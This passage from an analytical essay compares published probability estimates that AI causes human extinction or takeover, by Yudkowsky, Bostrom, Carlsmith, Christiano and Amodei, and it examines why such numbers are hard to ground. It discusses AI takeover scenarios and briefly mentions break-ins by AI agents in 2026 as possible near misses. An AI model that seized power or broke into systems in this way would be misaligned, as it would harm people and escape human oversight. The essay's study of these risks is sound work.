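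Philosophers disagree about how bad extinction is apart from the deaths it involves. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres distinguishes the view that extinction is bad only because of how it comes about from the view that losing the future is a further harm. A third view is that extinction would be good. Bostrom's models are closest to the first view, because they count the years of life people lose and add no further harm for there being nobody left.

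But people who already exist may want humanity to continue. If so, even a person-affecting view should count extinction as a loss to them, unless it counts only their health and length of life. Bostrom includes people's concern for their relatives but expects it roughly to cancel out, since grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren might want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. A wish for humanity to have a future doesn't cancel out, because it is always a reason to choose the safer date.

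Bostrom replied to such objections that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people in the distant future, and often leave their successors with debts. That is true, but a person can care much more about his neighbours than about people in the year 3000 and still be appalled by a one-in-five chance that no one will be alive then.

### Whose decision it is

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that Bostrom's models describe what people want. He thinks the average person would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, and a dying person might well choose differently. But it is a good reason to ask people before assuming they would risk their lives for a longer life expectancy.

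Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to retreat from a bold claim to a modest one. If critics call the policy reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what a particular moral view implies. Bostrom did state his limits clearly, including that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Yet he ends with a slogan that reads like advice. In one version of the paper, he also writes that it "becomes clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in another he calls this only "plausible". A policymaker who remembers the slogan and the surgery could easily forget the qualifications.

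Häggström's strongest objection is about consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build a superintelligence, though he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Bostrom never discusses consent, although his analogy raises the issue, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission even for an operation that is clearly worth the risk. A majority vote wouldn't remove the conflict between people with different interests. Young people who would rather wait would have to share the risk if the majority chose to build, and a vote against building would deny some of the old and sick what they saw as their only chance to survive.

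## What the cases share and why the numbers are hard to ground

The eight attempts to weigh AI against something else differ in the odds they give, the events they estimate, and the alternatives they compare AI with.

| Case | Event | Number | Compared with | Source of the number | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | A superintelligence is benevolent, if one exists | 50%, or 10–70% depending on the day | Uploading (1%), with a nanotechnology war approaching | Evidence both ways and no theory | Building AI as fast as possible |
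| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster from any cause | At least 25% | Nanotechnology arriving before superintelligence | Personal judgement | Speeding up superintelligence relative to nanotechnology |
| Yudkowsky, Salamon and Shulman, 2008–2011 | AI goes well, with or without emulation first | None | Emulated or enhanced people first | Arguments about minds and the order of technologies | Working on Friendly AI (Yudkowsky); hoping for emulation first (all three) |
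| Surveys, 2008–2026 | Extinction or something nearly as bad | Medians from 0.4% to about 50% | Almost nothing | Many people's judgement | Public warnings |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | AI systems permanently take power by 2070 | 5%, later over 10% | Nothing | Six estimated steps, multiplied | Taking the danger seriously |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Close to 100% | A worldwide ban, then enhanced researchers | A theory of how training shapes aims | The ban |
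| Amodei, 2025 | AI goes "really, really badly" | 25% | Less careful companies building it | Personal judgement | Staying in the race |
| Bostrom, 2026 | A new superintelligence kills everyone | No estimate; launching beats never launching up to 97% | Never building it, or building it later | Death rates | Building quickly, then pausing before full use |

How dangerous people think AI is explains little of what they advise. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave a superintelligence an even chance of being hostile and wanted to build one as soon as possible. Amodei puts the danger at 25% and wants the industry to slow down. Their advice differs mainly because they expected different things to happen if they waited. Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence before a nanotechnology war broke out, while Amodei is competing with other companies, which might agree to wait.

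Only Yudkowsky in 1999 and Bostrom in 2026 put numbers on both sides of their comparisons. Bostrom's death rates are the only figures in the table that come from counting.

### No past cases and no theory

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Every source on AI in their review relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data or a model. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had complained that no estimate of the risk of human extinction used a rigorous method.

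In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, deducing it from a theory, or showing a record of good judgement. For asteroids, scientists can combine the first two, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, which people have proposed as similar events for AI, don't help to estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

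The choice of past cases can determine the answer. Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky applied to nuclear weapons, gives a one-in-three chance that AI destroys the world if nuclear weapons are the only precedent. Adding nine other dangerous technologies that the world survived lowers the chance to one in twelve. With no precedents, it is one in two, which happens to be Yudkowsky's figure from 1999.

The record also leaves out every transition that nobody survived. People can only look back on a history without such a catastrophe, however likely it was. Beard and colleagues discuss near misses as a partial remedy. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of records will probably contain no impact, but it may contain several close passes that reveal the danger. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 might also be near misses, but nobody knows how close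 those agents came to doing something irreversible, whereas astronomers can measure how close an asteroid came.

Extrapolating from the harm AI has already done doesn't work either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would give a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

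A theory could make up for the missing record, but agreeing on a method of calculation isn't enough. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the chance that influenza research causes a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes. The results differed by a factor of more than ten million, even though laboratories have a history of accidents. Carlsmith's six premises have much less history behind them.

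### Yudkowsky's objections in 2004

Yudkowsky himself attacked numbers of this kind. In January 2004 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested on the SL4 mailing list that it might be much easier to build an AI with a 1% or 20% chance of being Friendly than one with a 99.99% chance. If so, he thought, it would make sense to spread many AIs across space.

Yudkowsky answered with a story about an Australian who thinks his chance of winning the lottery is 50/50, because either he wins or he doesn't. The man later lowers this to 20%, which leaves him hopeful without much risk of disappointment. He then puts his ticket under a hat and plans to lift the hat twenty times, which he thinks gives him a 99% chance of seeing a winning ticket. Yudkowsky listed five errors in this sort of reasoning:

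- confusing how plausible something seems with how often it happens
- giving a probability without a theory powerful enough to calculate one
- treating closely linked chances as independent, like twenty looks at one ticket
- dividing the odds equally between winning and losing, when only individual tickets are equally likely
- admitting to a "1%" chance of success as a substitute for solving the problem

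He argued that calculating that a badly built AI had a 1% chance of being Friendly would take far more skill than building a Friendly one. He also cited research in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value should fall outside such ranges 2% of the time, but the figure he had seen most often was 45%.

These objections also apply to his other estimates. In 1999 he gave equal odds to a kind and an unkind superintelligence, much as the Australian did with winning and losing. Nanotechnology also did not arrive within his 95% range.

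He could defend the near-certainty he expressed in 2025 by arguing that confidence doesn't always require a calculation, since anyone can be sure that a random heap of parts isn't a working engine. That is reasonable, but his case then depends entirely on his disputed theory of training.

### Several events under one name

Christiano's estimates from 2023 show how much definitions matter, because one person made all of them at the same time. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down these estimates, in which "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

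| Event | Chance | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths for other reasons, 15% other mistakes |

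Christiano could truthfully give his p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* also lists mistakes that could happen without an AI takeover, including permanent dystopias and unwise commitments.

The difference can reverse a decision. In the comparison rule, a good outcome requires avoiding everything in the last row, so *p* is 0.54. If waiting has a 65% chance of a good outcome, it is the better choice. Someone who used the 22% would set *p* at 0.78 and choose AI. They would be comparing the chance of avoiding a takeover with the chance of a good future, which is much harder to achieve.

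Christiano asked readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days, and that only the 15% was closely related to his own work.

The chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, groups people by whether they think external controls on AI can work. This grouping is more informative than a ranking by percentage, because two people who both say 20% may be worried about different things.

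### Estimates that depend on the response

An astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that do what they ask.

Christiano ran into this problem when someone asked him about the risk of an AI takeover if nobody tried to prevent it. He guessed about 50% for AI that humans build, compared with his usual 15%. If people never tried, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely. But he doubted that the question was fully coherent.

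Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep working on each risk about as hard as they do now, and suspect that this usually overstates the danger. An estimate can also change the risk, which may fall if governments sign a treaty because of a high p(doom), or rise if they relax because of a low one.

People find it even harder to estimate the chances of their own projects. In 2013 the LessWrong post *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* asked what supported that estimate and what would count as success. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that hardly anyone else was doing this work, so MIRI could expect to make a real difference. For him, success meant building a Friendly AI, though he would be content if somebody else built it with MIRI's help.

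A commenter called Furcas replied that this was a reason to expect progress, but not necessarily success. MIRI would have only one attempt, and it was racing people with the easier task of building any self-improving AI. Getting 80% of the way there would be worth nothing if everyone died first.

Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought Furcas was too pessimistic about humanity and too optimistic about MIRI's importance. He argued that if a few dozen people could make AI safe within fifty years, a few hundred AI systems not much smarter than people but running 1,200 times faster could do it in under a month. He also expected many more researchers to join in as the danger became obvious. For both reasons, he thought humanity had a decent chance even without MIRI. He thought MIRI had lowered existential risk by less than 10%, but still considered it worth funding because even a much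 smaller reduction would be worth a great deal.

Yudkowsky told Furcas that he didn't know how to estimate the chance of doing something apparently impossible. "We can work out what the probability of success was after we have succeeded," he wrote. But a single success would show only that the chance wasn't zero, and the kind of failure he feared would leave nobody alive to make an estimate. A donor choosing between MIRI and another charity has to consider the odds, even if a researcher may do better work without worrying about them.

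### Linked guesses and neglected alternatives

Multiplying the probabilities of steps as if they were independent leads to the multiple-stage fallacy, and combining the opinions of a group can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose three people estimate the chance that someone builds a superintelligence and the chance that it then kills everyone. Their answers are 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives an overall risk of 25%. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, and the median of those is 9%. Beard and colleagues warn that surveys about superintelligence can produce this discrepancy.

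They think highly of Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These can represent the links that a simple chain leaves out. But somebody has to supply a probability for every link, and by 2020 nobody had used such a network to study existential risk directly.

The same facts can also affect both sides of the comparison. If governments are bad at cooperating, companies are more likely to rush AI and a worldwide halt is more likely to fail. This would lower both *p* and *s*, so the better choice might stay the same.

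The odds for the alternatives are at least as uncertain as the odds for AI, and fewer people have examined them. The surveys barely covered them, and in the 1999 debate the only figure for uploading was Yudkowsky's own 1%.

Estimates of background risk are also less reliable than they look. Ord's are largely his own judgement, and even estimates for natural hazards can be wrong. Beard and colleagues report that volcanologists often consider one widely cited estimate for supervolcanoes too pessimistic.

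### Nobody left to keep score

A forecaster without data or a theory can still ask people to trust his record, but a record is a poor guide to forecasts of extinction. Nobody would be left after an extinction to mark down the forecasters who considered it unlikely, and humanity's survival wouldn't prove that someone who put the risk at 10% was wrong. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on human extinction, but it can't reward the winners if extinction happens, so it asks users to answer "in good faith".

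Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an ordinary forecasting record can't be used to identify someone who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

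The problem is less severe than this example suggests, because few of its questions are about rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens. If those estimates were right, there was only a 5% chance that none would happen, so the estimates were probably too high. Finding 300 events that resemble AI destroying humanity would be much harder. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, they wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who said, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

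The 2022 persuasion tournament partly avoided the long wait for results by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This gave them a reason to think carefully before the outcomes were known, but it also rewarded them for sharing the group's mistakes. In any future tournament, participants could start from the published medians.

### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI based on these probabilities. In their view, a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of risks and help even if the risk is negligible.

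Seth Baum argues in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that people should take any action that reduces a risk and has no downside, whatever the size of the risk. But building a superintelligence can end in disaster, and so can waiting, so that rule doesn't help people choose between them.

Supporters of estimates can reply that choosing between building AI now and waiting implies a probability anyway. Suppose a person cares only about whether humanity reaches a good outcome, and waiting has a 60% chance of leading to one. Building now makes sense only if they think AI has a better than 60% chance of going well, even if they never state a number. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that assigning probabilities helps people find the most important uncertainties and see who makes accurate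 predictions about AI progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that if the risks are so uncertain, nobody can be confident of that either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about freedom doesn't depend on that claim, but it could also count against building superintelligence, because doing so would expose people to a danger they never accepted.

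An older version of this dispute concerned the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell wrote in the comments on its *Singularity Summit* (2010) that he couldn't comfortably put the Institute's chance of success above any threshold, however low. He would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he thought that when a story had no serious evidence behind it, his mind couldn't assign it a low enough probability, and acting on it would be foolish.

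Nick Beckstead, another commenter, replied that people can be confident of a minimum probability without having an exact estimate. He didn't know how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but he would put the chance at one in a thousand or more. He added that ignoring existential risks is itself a choice. His general point is sound, but people know how copper prices have behaved, which makes his minimum easier to believe than one for a new research institute.

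*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests reporting the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces and three unknown ones. One visible face has a star and the other two are blank, so between one and four of the six faces have a star. He calls the lower limit Belief and the upper limit Plausibility. Someone who has to give a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

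Two experts who both give a p(doom) of 25% can differ in the same way. One might have strong evidence, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and the rest to safety, while the other has almost no evidence, divided in the same proportion. A policymaker should know which expert he is listening to, because more research could easily change the second one's estimate. But he still has to decide, and a range of probabilities may not settle the decision, just as a range from one in six to four in six doesn't settle whether to take an even-money bet on the star.

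### What people can check

Some people who estimate the risk of extinction also make short-run forecasts, which can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from 2022 that were settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the group median was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than simply extending past trends.

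These results weaken any claim that superforecasters' records make their lower estimates of extinction more trustworthy. They also favour neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters. Accuracy over the next three years may be a poor guide to accuracy about 2100 anyway. Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters did much worse on questions more than a year ahead.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes further tournaments that would hold people accountable for short-term accuracy. These would be most useful if worried and unworried forecasters expected different answers to the questions.

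People can also check whether a conclusion holds across a wide range of inputs. Suppose all we know about waiting is that *s* lies between 0.3 and 0.95 and *q* between 0.4 and 0.9. Waiting then has between a 12% and an 86% chance of a good outcome.

| Chance that AI built now goes well | Better choice |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | Waiting, for every *s* and *q* in these ranges |
| Between 12% and 85% | Depends on *s* and *q* |
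| 90% or more | AI, for every *s* and *q* in these ranges |

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about AI, they don't need precise estimates for the alternatives. Amodei does, because his estimate of a 75% chance that things go very well falls in the middle row of the table. The ranges also matter, because with *s* below 0.05, as Yudkowsky's 1999 forecasts implied, even AI with a 10% chance of going well would be the better choice.

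In Bostrom's 2026 models, when he counts only years of life, without discounting, launching a superintelligence at some point beats never launching one for every starting risk from 5% to 95% and every rate of progress in his table. But the best launch date varies with those inputs, from immediately to 31 years away, so the table gives little support to any particular date unless someone can first estimate the risk and how fast research will reduce it.
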